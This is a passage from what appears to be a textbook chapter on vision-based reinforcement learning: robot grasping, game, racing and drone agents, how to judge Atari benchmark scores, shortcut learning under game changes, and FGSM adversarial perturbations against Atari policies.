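Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin without telling the algorithm where the objects were. The reward was 1 if the arm lifted something and 0 if it didn't, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step to encourage speed. Software checked each attempt by comparing camera images after the arm had dropped the object back into the bin, so the robots could practise unsupervised at night and at weekends.

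The network received a 472 × 472 colour image from a camera behind the arm, along with the gripper's height above the floor and whether the gripper was open. An action specified how far to move and turn the gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to stop.

DQN can list the Q-value of every joystick position, but it can't do this for every movement of a gripper, which can move any distance in any direction. QT-Opt's network therefore takes an action as input and returns its Q-value. To choose an action, the program scores 64 random ones, keeps the six with the highest Q-values, and draws another 64 from a bell curve fitted to those six. It then uses the best action found.

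Seven robot arms attempted 580,000 grasps on roughly 1,000 different objects over four months, or about 800 robot hours. Random movements would almost never have lifted anything, so the first data came from a hand-written script that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. The learned policy took over once it succeeded half the time. Because Q-learning can learn from actions that an older policy chose, each new experiment could reuse all the earlier grasps.

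Trained on these grasps alone, QT-Opt picked up new objects in 87% of attempts. Another 28,000 grasps with the latest policy raised this to 96%. An earlier method that evaluated only the next grasp reached 78%. The policy also learned to try again when an object slipped and to knock over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up.

In that test, the arm put each object back, so it never had to clear the hardest ones. When one robot had to empty a bin of 28 objects, its success rate over 30 attempts was 76%, and it emptied the bin in two of five trials. The last few objects were usually small and often got stuck in a corner.

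In a shorter training run on stored grasps, the success rate rose from 53% with the image alone to 58% when the network was also given the gripper's status, and to 70% when it was given the gripper's height as well. The image should in principle reveal both facts, but supplying them directly meant that the network didn't have to learn to extract them.

### Remembering what is out of sight

In the Capture the Flag mode of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game, each team tries to carry off the other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play in teams of two, using colour images and the points players earn during the game. Each game used a new random map, so the agents had to learn to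 explore and couldn't memorise a layout.

The agent combines two recurrent networks, which carry information forward in time. One updates at every step. The other updates only every 5 to 20 steps, which encourages it to represent slower changes. Both can use a separate memory. On indoor maps, once the agent had found the entrances to the two bases, it mostly recalled memories formed at those entrances.

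Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing, because a game involves thousands of actions but only one result. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own rewards for 13 kinds of scoring event, such as capturing a flag. They trained 30 agents together. From time to time, the program replaced a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one and changed some of the copy's reward values by 20%. Rewards that led to more wins spread through the population.

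In a tournament with 40 experienced players, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of humans. Part of this advantage came from faster reactions and better accuracy. The agents took 258 milliseconds to fire at an opponent who had just appeared, compared with 559 for humans, and hit 80% of the time, compared with 48%. But when Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did. The agents also had disadvantages, since they received lower-resolution images and rarely hit distant opponents.

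Two professional games testers then played against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours, the testers could win consistently by mapping the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games. The agents were no longer learning, so they couldn't adapt when opponents worked out how they played.

### Racing with a better-informed critic

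An actor-critic agent needs its critic only during training, so the critic can use information that will not be available after training. This arrangement, called an asymmetric actor-critic, is common in vision-based racing.

*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) used it to beat the best human drivers in time trials, where only one car is on the track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) added 19 opponents, which can block the view of the track and of each other.

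Lee and colleagues' policy received a 64 × 64 colour image from the front of the car, along with the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, and its steering, throttle and brake settings. Only the critic received 177 points marking the edges of the track for the next six seconds of driving, and the position, speed and acceleration of up to seven cars ahead and seven behind.

The agent started last in four-lap races against the game's built-in drivers. On the Tokyo track, it won by larger margins than a human champion did against the same opponents. On the Sarthe track, it beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars. When the critic had only the policy's inputs, the agent failed to win most of its races. Without a recurrent layer to keep track of the other cars, the agent couldn't overtake anyone.

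These results come from a simulator in favourable conditions. Sending images from the console to the training computers took time, so Lee and colleagues made the game pause until each action arrived. The agent therefore didn't learn to deal with delay. It also drove only one type of car on each track, in fixed weather, and never raced against people directly.

### From simulated drones to real ones

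A policy trained in simulation can fail on a real machine because the images look different or because the machine moves differently. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation*, reduced the difference in images by removing most of their content. Their drone flies through a series of gates, and its policy receives only its last three actions and an 84 × 84 picture of the gates' inner edges. A simulator can draw these edges in under a tenth of a millisecond, without imitating real lighting or backgrounds. The simulator also put 10% of the edge segments in random places so the policy would learn to tolerate errors.

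During training, the critic also received the drone's true position, orientation and speed, and the position of the next gate. In real flight, a separate network found the gate edges in the camera image, and the policy flew the drone at up to 40 km/h. Both ran on a ground computer, which received the video after a 33 ms delay.

*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) moves all the computation onto the drone and controls the motors directly. Its policy receives the drone's rotation rates, its rotor speeds and a black-and-white mask of the gates. The policy learns in a world model based on DreamerV3's. During training, this model learns to reconstruct values supplied by the simulator, rather than the image. These values are the drone's true position, speed and orientation, the angle of its camera, and physical properties that vary between drones. In flight, the model estimates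 them from the mask and the sensors.

The real drone reached 21 metres per second, or 76 km/h, and accelerations of six times gravity. As its battery ran down, it estimated how much power its motors could still produce and changed its path accordingly. Verraest and colleagues say this performance is probably at champion level, based on speed and acceleration rather than a race against people.

Their comparison of five recent systems shows why claims of transfer to the real world need care. Three flew real drones while a computer tracked each drone's position and drew the images its policy received. These flights test whether the policy can handle a real drone's movement, but not a real camera. Geles and colleagues' drone and SkyDreamer passed both tests, although neither policy received the raw image. A separately trained network first extracted the gates from the image, much as hand-written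 programs extracted features from Atari screens before DQN.

### A robot that plays Atari

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, describe a robot that learns to play Atari games without any practice in simulation. Keen Technologies, where most of them work, built it for under $1,000. A small computer runs the Arcade Learning Environment and shows the game on a five-inch screen at 60 frames a second. A webcam films the screen and sends the images to a desktop computer, which runs the agent. Three motors then move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button.

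Square black-and-white markers at the corners of the screen let the software find the game in the camera image and straighten it. Another marker shows whether the reward is 1, 0 or −1, so the agent doesn't have to read the score, and every scoring event counts the same, as in DQN. A final marker changes with each new reward, so the software can tell two rewards in quick succession from a single one.

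The game keeps running while the agent chooses and carries out an action. To measure the delay, Javed and colleagues displayed a marker that called for a particular action and timed how long the joystick's electrical signal took to change. The delay was about 165 ms, which is similar to a person's reaction time and doesn't include the time a neural network would need to choose an action. The game shows about ten new frames in that time, so in Pong the ball has already moved when the paddle starts to respond.

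The agent's design suits these conditions. It sends each action as soon as it has chosen one and learns afterwards. Its input consists of running averages of recent camera images and of its recent actions. It needs the actions because, with the delay, the latest image doesn't yet show the effect of a command that the motors are still carrying out. The targets for its value estimates add up real rewards over 12 camera frames, or 0.4 seconds, which is longer than the delay.

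Javed and colleagues trained the agent on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo for five and a half hours each and repeated every experiment four or five times. The experiments took about 145 hours of play in total, and nobody had to intervene. The agent improved in all six games, and its results were similar from run to run. Each run lasted less than 1% of the 38 days that DQN played, but the results aren't directly comparable with DQN's scores because Javed and colleagues report the average reward per step since training began.

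Running for so long without a breakdown took several redesigns. The plastic gears in the first motors wore out, and the motors' jerky movements then wore out the joystick. The final version moves more smoothly and has a safety reflex. If a motor draws too much current, which usually means it is pushing against something, the software stops the movement and cuts the motor's force for a millisecond.

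In a second experiment, Javed and colleagues trained policies for six hours, then tested them on the same robot and on a second robot of the same design with a different joystick. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, especially in the games where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it.

The agent had evidently learned where the ball was going, but its timing was specific to the first robot. It had to release the joystick slightly before the paddle reached the right place, and how early depended on that robot's motors and joystick. If the second joystick took one frame longer to respond, the paddle would travel one frame too far. A near miss in Pong loses a point just as a wide miss does, so a small mechanical difference can cause a large drop in score.

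Javed and colleagues then let the agent keep learning on the new robot in two games, and its performance improved again. This suggests the policy needed only some adjustment, although two games are too few to show how well this works in general. If two robots of the same design differ this much, a simulator will probably differ more from either of them. SkyDreamer estimates the differences during flight, while Physical Atari trains the agent on the robot itself.

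### Starting from pretrained models

Training the whole network from random weights remains common for fast, narrow tasks. The racing, drone and joystick policies described here all learned to act without first imitating a person or starting from a general-purpose model. Researchers used pretraining mainly for vision, as with Levine and colleagues' ImageNet filters and the separate networks that find gates for the drones.

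Robots that follow written instructions and agents that use a computer through screenshots now often start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from large collections of images and text what a mug or a "Submit" button looks like. Developers usually train the model first to imitate recorded actions, then use reinforcement learning to raise its success rate. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which works from screenshots, and Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, which controls robot arms, both followed this general approach in 2025.

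Pretraining can help when rewards are hard to find, as in Montezuma's Revenge, because a pretrained model may succeed often enough to start learning from them. QT-Opt used a hand-written script for the same purpose, but the script only covered grasping. A pretrained model can provide a starting point for many tasks, including ones that have no script or simulator.

The main drawback of using large models is that they take longer to choose each action. The delay matters little for filling in a web form, but Lee and colleagues' racing agent acts ten times a second, and Levine and colleagues' robot arm acts twenty times. General knowledge of images also doesn't give a model precise timing. Vision-language models lost to specialised agents in most of the *AtariBench* games, and Physical Atari's misses in Pong show how little error such games allow.

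## Checking what a reported score shows

Mnih and colleagues called DQN's control "human-level" because it scored more than 75% of one person's score in 29 of 49 games. Later researchers have called agents "superhuman" when their average passed 100% of the human score. Judging either claim requires knowing who the human was, how the researchers tested the agent and averaged its scores, and how many times they trained it. It also helps to know whether the agent can still play when the game changes slightly.

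### Which human?

The human in the 2015 comparison was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. Mnih and colleagues used the average score from those episodes. The tester played at normal speed and could not pause, save or reload. The sound was off, which was fair because the agent had no sound either. But the baseline is one person's average after brief practice, and the 75% threshold counts an agent as comparable even if it scores well below that average.

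Comparing an agent with a different human can change the result completely. Suppose an agent scores 20 in Pong, about the same as DQN. The table compares that score with four possible players, using the random-play score published with each one. For the perfect player, it uses the testers' random-play score.

| Reference player | Player's score | Agent's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants, 10 to 15 minutes' practice | −15.2 | 748% |
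| Expert in the 2013 DQN paper | −3 | 232% |
| Professional testers in the Agent57 paper | 14.6 | 115% |
| Perfect player | 21 | 98% |

The scores for the online participants and the professional testers come from Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) replaced the tester's score with the human world record, which they found for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow's median is over 200% on that scale, but its published scores have a median of 4.2% on a scale where the world record is 100%. Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

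World records are a harsh standard because a record is the best game anyone has reported, often after several hours of continuous play, whereas an agent's score is an average over many games. The time limit on agents' games explains little of the gap, however. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow themselves and removed the limit, its median score rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record.

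The reported reasons for the low scores differ by game. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring one reward of 300, but DQN and Rainbow clip every reward to 1 during training, so the agent earns more by knocking pins down one at a time. In River Raid, shooting a fuel tank scores points immediately, while collecting it lets the player fly further. The agent shoots the tanks and soon runs out of fuel. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappears whenever it changes level and spent the rest of training collecting it.

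Later agents come closer to the world records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four with medians between 25% and 51% of the record. All four scored at least 90% of the record in Boxing, but none reached 5% in Bank Heist. LBC has a mean of over 10,000% on the usual scale and still falls short of the world records, so a reader who sees a percentage in the thousands should check what 100% stands for.

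### Time limits and other test rules

Two equally good agents can get different scores because their developers tested them under different rules. Some researchers stop each game after five minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so a game six times as long gives about six times the score. Several leading agents have almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survive until the limit, so readers can learn almost nothing about the algorithms from the differences between those scores.

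Some published scores are wrong. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that PPO's published Atlantis score of 2.3 million is more than an agent could plausibly earn in 30 minutes. In Asterix, the score counter resets to zero at a million and the emulator returns a reward of minus one million, so an agent that plays almost perfectly can finish with a lower score than a weaker one.

Training rules differ too. Some agents treat a lost life as the end of the game, and some receive only the joystick actions that have an effect in that game. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow without these two aids, and with some randomness added to its actions, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the record. This drop of 1.6 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap they found between DQN and Rainbow trained under the same rules. A new algorithm could therefore look much better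 than older ones just because its developers used easier rules.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Suppose an agent has these human-normalised scores in eight games:

3000%, 400%, 150%, 110%, 90%, 60%, 20%, 0%

The mean is 3830 / 8 = 479%. The median is halfway between the two middle scores, 110 and 90, so it is 100%. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the top two and bottom two scores and averages the rest:

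(150 + 110 + 90 + 60) / 4 = 102.5%

One game contributes 375 of the 479 percentage points in this agent's mean score, and without that game the mean is 119%. If the agent doubled its score in that game and scored the same in the others, the mean would rise to 854%. The mean reflects the total of the normalised scores, which is rarely what readers want to know, and it would be misleading to conclude from it that the agent plays nearly five times as well as a human.

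The median supports the claim that the agent does at least as well as the human in about half the games. It depends only on the middle of the list, so it may not change when the agent improves. If the agent's score in its sixth-best game rose from 60% to 85%, the median would stay at 100%, while the IQM would rise to 109%. The IQM is a better measure of typical performance because it averages the middle half of the scores, which still excludes the 3000%.

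The median and the IQM would both stay the same if the agent's score in its second-worst game fell from 20% to 0%. Anyone who needs an agent that never fails badly should check the scores for individual games, or at least the lowest one. The Agent57 paper reports that its agent beat the human baseline in all 57 games, a claim that depends on the agent's lowest score.

### How many training runs?

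Training the same agent twice gives two different networks, because the initial weights, the exploration and the order of the stored examples are all random. Researchers set these random choices with a number called a seed, so "five seeds" means five separate training runs. Playing 100 test games with one trained network measures that network accurately, but it doesn't replace separate training runs, because the next run may produce a much better or worse network.

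Training took Toromanoff and colleagues nearly a week per game, or about a year of GPU time for the full benchmark, so they trained each agent once on every game and five times on only 14 games. On those 14 games, the median typically varied by about 0.2 percentage points between runs. On the full set, their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of 3.1%, compared with 2.8% for Rainbow. That 0.3-point gap isn't much larger than the variation between runs, although a median over 58 games should vary less than one over 14.

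Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting a confidence interval for the combined score, calculated by a method called the stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM, or another summary, from the drawn runs.
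3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The method can work with few runs per game because it resamples each game's runs separately. Three runs of one game give only ten different combinations, but three runs of each of 26 games give 10²⁶. Agarwal and colleagues found that the interquartile mean (IQM) needs fewer runs than the median to reach a small uncertainty. This makes sense because the median depends on one or two games and can jump when a single run goes well.

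They also found that intervals from three runs are too narrow. Resampling so few runs understates how much they vary. For a simple average, this alone makes the interval about 18% too narrow with three runs and about 5% too narrow with ten. EfficientZero's IQM of 102% on Atari 100k, for example, comes from three runs per game, so a difference of a few points between it and another agent means little. Even an interval that is wide enough covers only the variation between runs on the chosen games and gives no information about other games.

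Many researchers test a network at intervals during training and report its highest score, which adds another error by favoring lucky tests. Suppose the network's true average stays at 100 and each test is typically off by 10 points in either direction. The best of ten tests will then average about 115. Toromanoff and colleagues avoid this error by averaging the scores from the last 100 training games at a fixed point in training. Testing the saved network again on fresh games would also remove it.

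### Playing from memory

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same game. A five-minute game has 18,000 frames, or 4,500 decisions. A program could therefore get a high score by playing back a list of that many joystick positions without looking at the screen. The evolutionary method that Mnih and colleagues compared with DQN tended to find such sequences.

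In 2015, Mnih and colleagues guarded against memorised play in two ways. They began each test game with a random number of no-ops, steps on which the agent does nothing, so that enemies and other moving objects would be in different places. They also made 5% of the agent's actions random, or about 225 of the 4,500 decisions. No-ops alone are weak protection because the usual limit of 30 allows only about 30 different openings, and everything after the opening is deterministic.

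Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The emulator repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence depends on ten changes of action at exact moments, the probability that all ten happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. An agent that reacts to the screen can correct for a late action. Their tests fit this explanation. According to Toromanoff and colleagues' summary, sticky actions severely hurt an algorithm that relied on determinism but left DQN largely unaffected.

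Some researchers think determinism is acceptable during training. Go-Explore (2019) reported a record score in Montezuma's Revenge for an agent trained without randomness, and argued for separate benchmarks with and without it. Training without randomness could be reasonable for an agent that will train in a simulator and then face randomness in testing. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer randomness in both training and testing because real tasks don't offer an exact replay. A paper should say which rules it used, and a high score from a test without randomness is a reason for suspicion.

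### Changing the game after training

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 49 games in their 2015 paper, whereas the same human tester played all of them. The scores show that one training method works in many games, but the network that plays Breakout can't play Pong.

Even within one game, a network can score highly for the wrong reason. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. A network that relies on the opponent's paddle can score as well as one that relies on the ball. This is called shortcut learning, where a network uses a cue that works during training but isn't what the task is about. Maps of the pixels that most affect the network's choices don't reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

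Blüml and colleagues looked for shortcuts in how agents play using HackAtari, a program that changes games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This doesn't make the game harder for a player who watches the ball. HackAtari offers more than 224 such variations across 33 games.

The researchers took agents that had trained on the original games, usually for 200 million frames, and tested them on 32 variations of 17 games without further training. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, with sticky actions. For comparison, they paid people online to each play one of 15 games. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. The analysis covers 128 of the 160 people who finished,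 with eight or nine per game.

The table gives scores before and after some of the changes.

| Game | Change | Humans | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
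| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stop moving | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Blüml and colleagues measure the change relative to random play, since some versions are easier even for a player who presses buttons at random:

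change = [(new score − new random) − (old score − old random)] / |old score − old random|

In Breakout, random play scores about 1 in both versions. The change for PPO is (3 − 390) / 390, or −99%, while the change for the humans is about +32%.

Humans improved in 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the other agents that learned from pixels generally lost more. But removing the mountains from Star Gunner reduced DQN's performance by only about 14%, and IMPALA still averaged above the professional testers across the changed games.

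In Space Invaders, a shift of three pixels on the console's screen lowered DQN's score by almost nine-tenths, although nobody computed the shift to mislead the network. Many people would not notice the change, which is about 1.6 pixels in the 84 × 84 image that DQN receives.

The human comparison has some weaknesses. Everyone played the changed version last, after at least 25 minutes on the original, so some of the improvement could be practice. Practice probably doesn't explain the fivefold rise in Kangaroo scores, but it could explain the small gains in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, where the confidence intervals overlap. People also kept learning during the test, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. In the changed version of Pong, DQN scored −15, close to the humans' −12. The experiment shows that the agents lost skill that the humans kept, but it doesn't show that people outplay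 the agents in every changed game.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a newer experiment. For *JAXtari*, they rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change the rules directly and run thousands of copies on one GPU. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games performed worse on most of the modified versions, including some that made the game easier. This confirms the pattern in new software, but the confirmation isn't fully independent because several of the same researchers worked on HackAtari.

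### "They were never trained for this"

An obvious objection is that these tests are unfair. If the ball in Breakout was never red during training, nothing in its training taught the network that colour doesn't matter, whereas a person playing the changed game has years of experience with balls of every colour. On this view, the agents did what their developers trained them to do, and the drop in score shows a gap in the training data.

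I think this reply is right about the cause and doesn't rescue the headline.

A score from the original game is evidence about that exact game, with that opponent and those colours. A headline such as "learned to play Breakout" suggests a skill that survives a change of colour, and Mnih and colleagues set the goal of using past experience in new situations. Extra training often restores performance after a change, as Javed and colleagues found when they moved their joystick robot's policy to a second robot.

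The reply is stronger for some changes than for others. Turning the ball red does not change the correct action on any screen, so a failure there must come from how the network processes the image. Removing the enemies from Seaquest or Kangaroo makes the game safer but also removes a source of points, so an agent that had learned to score by fighting would need a new strategy. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, and they recommend reporting changes to the images, rules and rewards separately.

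Another way to answer the reply is to train agents on varied games and test them on new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates every level and the player has to reach a coin. Agents trained on a fixed set of levels did worse on levels they had never seen, even when the training set was surprisingly large, but more training levels narrowed the gap. Deeper image networks and random changes to the images also helped. Procgen (2020) extends the approach to 16 games.

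Variety in training helps an agent avoid a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails during training. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far end of the level, so an agent that runs to the end gets every reward. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They had trained on thousands of different levels without learning that the coin was the goal, because it was at the end of every one.

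### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

If networks pick up the wrong cues from pixels, one remedy is to give them a description of the objects on the screen. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that work this way, all trained with PPO. Some received masks, which are images that show where the objects are and omit the background. Others received lists of the objects' positions and sizes.

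These inputs helped most when only the appearance changed. An agent given binary masks, which record where objects are but not their colours, scored 259 in the original Breakout and 256 with the red ball and paddle, while the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4. This is expected, since recolouring an object barely changes its mask. The designers had removed the misleading cue by hand, so the network didn't have to learn to ignore it.

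The results were mixed when the rules changed. In Pong with the motionless opponent, the score of the agent with binary masks fell only from 19 to 12, while that of ordinary PPO fell from 18 to −15. But the masked agent's score fell from 8,425 to zero in Kangaroo without enemies, and from 33 to zero in Freeway with the cars stopped, even though crossing the road had become trivial. An agent can learn a shortcut about how objects behave as easily from a list of objects as from pixels.

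SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on properties of objects and relations between them, held up best, losing less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But some of the object-based agents started from much lower scores, and the agents that used masks were trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input.

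The object information was also unrealistically easy to get. Tools for Atari can read the objects' positions from the console's memory, and JAXtari supplies them directly from the game's program. A robot with a camera would need another network to find the objects, just as the racing drones needed one to find their gates. That network could learn shortcuts of its own, and the policy would act on its mistakes.

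## How a small change to the image changes the action

The three-pixel shift that ruined DQN's play in Space Invaders was not designed to do harm. An adversary who can choose the change may need to alter far less. In 2017, researchers cut the scores of many Atari agents by half or more by changing each pixel's brightness by at most a thousandth of the full range.

### Where an adversary can reach the image

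An agent's attack surface is the set of points at which an adversary can influence what the agent receives or learns. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. An agent that acts on images can be attacked at several points through its observations alone, because each image passes through several stages before it reaches the network.

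| Point of access | What an adversary could do there | What limits the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Add, move or repaint an object | The change has to work from every angle and in every light the camera meets |
| Camera | Shine a light at the lens or cover part of it | Blur and sensor noise wash out fine patterns |
| Stored image | Edit the pixels of a file or video feed | Each pixel has to be a whole number of grey levels |
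| Network input | Edit the numbers after the preparation routine | The adversary needs access to the agent's own software |

An attacker has finer control over individual pixels towards the bottom of the table, but needs access that is harder to get. Anyone can put a sticker on a wall, for example. Geles and colleagues' racing drone sent its video to a computer on the ground, so an attacker who broke into that link could have edited the stored images without touching the drone or its policy.

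A threat model states what the adversary can change, by how much, what they know about the agent and what they want. In most of the experiments below, the policy has finished training, and the adversary can alter the images it receives but not the game. The largest change allowed to any one pixel value in the input is called ε, measured on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white-box adversary has the network's weights and a black-box adversary doesn't. Some adversaries only want the agent to score low, while others want it to take a particular action.

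### The fast gradient sign method

During training, the program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The same calculation works with the weights fixed and the pixels as the variables. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to fool image classifiers, in what they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

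x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image, J is the loss, and ∇ₓJ holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the image. The sign function reduces each derivative to +1 or −1, so every number moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a weighted sum of these numbers, no other change of at most ε per number could raise it more. For a deep network this is only an approximation, but computing it takes just one forward and one backward pass through the network.

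A classifier's loss depends on the correct label, and a game screen doesn't come with one. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, solved this by assuming that the trained policy is good, so that the action it already prefers is the correct one. The loss is then

J = −log π(preferred action | x)

and raising it makes the preferred action less likely.

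DQN needs one more step, because it has no action probabilities. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a very slight change to the image usually leaves the same action on top. The derivative of its choice is therefore zero for almost every image, which gives FGSM no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, purely to calculate the attack:

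p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / sum of exp(Q(a′)) over all actions a′

Suppose the Q-values in Pong are 0.70 for "up", 0.65 for "stay" and 0.60 for "down". The softmax gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the loss is −log 0.35 = 1.05. FGSM shifts each pixel in the direction that increases the loss, which happens when Q(up) falls or either of the other Q-values rises. The agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the paddle stops moving once the attack has closed the 0.05 gap between "up" and "stay".

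The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image to steer the agent away from its preferred action, regardless of what the replacement action does. In Pong, the six joystick actions have only three different effects, so switching to an action with the same effect is harmless.

### Four games and three training methods

Huang and colleagues attacked agents in Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far an update can move the policy. All the agents used the smaller DQN network from 2013. For each game and method, they trained five policies from different random weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. They then altered the images as each policy played and averaged the scores over ten games.

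All three methods produced vulnerable policies in all four games. In many cases, FGSM with ε = 0.001 lowered the score by at least half. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The small differences between DQN's Q-values are a likely reason. However, the comparison between methods uses few policies, and in Seaquest only one A3C policy was good enough to include.

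A change of 0.001 to a pixel is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Such a file has 256 grey levels, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and saving the image rounds the change away. Huang and colleagues mention this to show that no person could see the attack. It also means that the adversary has to change the numbers inside the agent's software, after the last rounding. Someone with that much access could often replace the chosen action directly, so the result is better evidence of how sensitive the network is than of what a real attacker could do.

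Rounding protects the network only if it comes after the other processing. DQN's preprocessing reduces roughly every five screen pixels to one. If it averages them without rounding the result, changing one of the five by a whole grey level changes the average by about 0.0008, or roughly a fifth of a grey level. An adversary who could edit only the full-size image could therefore still change the network's input by less than one grey level.

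Goodfellow and colleagues altered each pixel of a picture by about one grey level, which changed the label that GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, gave it. A change of this size is large enough to survive when the image is stored but is still hard to see.

### Why so many tiny changes add up

The usual explanation is the number of inputs. DQN receives four images of 84 × 84 pixels, so its input is

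84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose every weight has the same size, g, but some are positive and some negative. FGSM changes each input by ε and matches the sign of the change to the sign of the weight, so all the effects add up. With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 inputs, the output shifts by 0.001 × 28,224 × g = 28.2g. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs. It is only 0.001 × √28,224 × g, or about 0.17g.

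| Inputs | Shift from aligned changes | Typical shift from random changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,224 (DQN's images) | 28.2g | 0.17g | 168 |
| 4 (a short list of positions and speeds) | 0.004g | 0.002g | 2 |

In the Pong example, the attack has to close a gap of 0.05 between the two Q-values. Let g now measure each input's effect on that gap. Aligned changes close it if g is 0.05 / 28.2 = 0.0018. Turning one pixel from black to white would then change the gap by only 0.0018, too little to matter in normal play.

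A network with more inputs may well have smaller weights, so comparing 28.2g with 0.004g exaggerates the effect of image size if g is not the same in both. The ratio in the last column doesn't depend on g, but it is only accurate if the weights are equal in size. If a few inputs matter much more than the rest, aligned changes have less of an advantage over random ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a linear model fails this way too, so a network doesn't need many layers or complicated behaviour to be easy to attack. They trained a logistic regression, a single weighted sum turned into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the images altered with FGSM at ε = 0.25. That is a large change, but the images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered digits.

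### Random noise compared with computed changes

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with FGSM perturbations in Pong, using an A3C agent that received images of 42 × 42 pixels. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to the score, but noise with a maximum of 0.05 or higher reduced it severely. FGSM was effective at 0.001, a fiftieth of 0.05.

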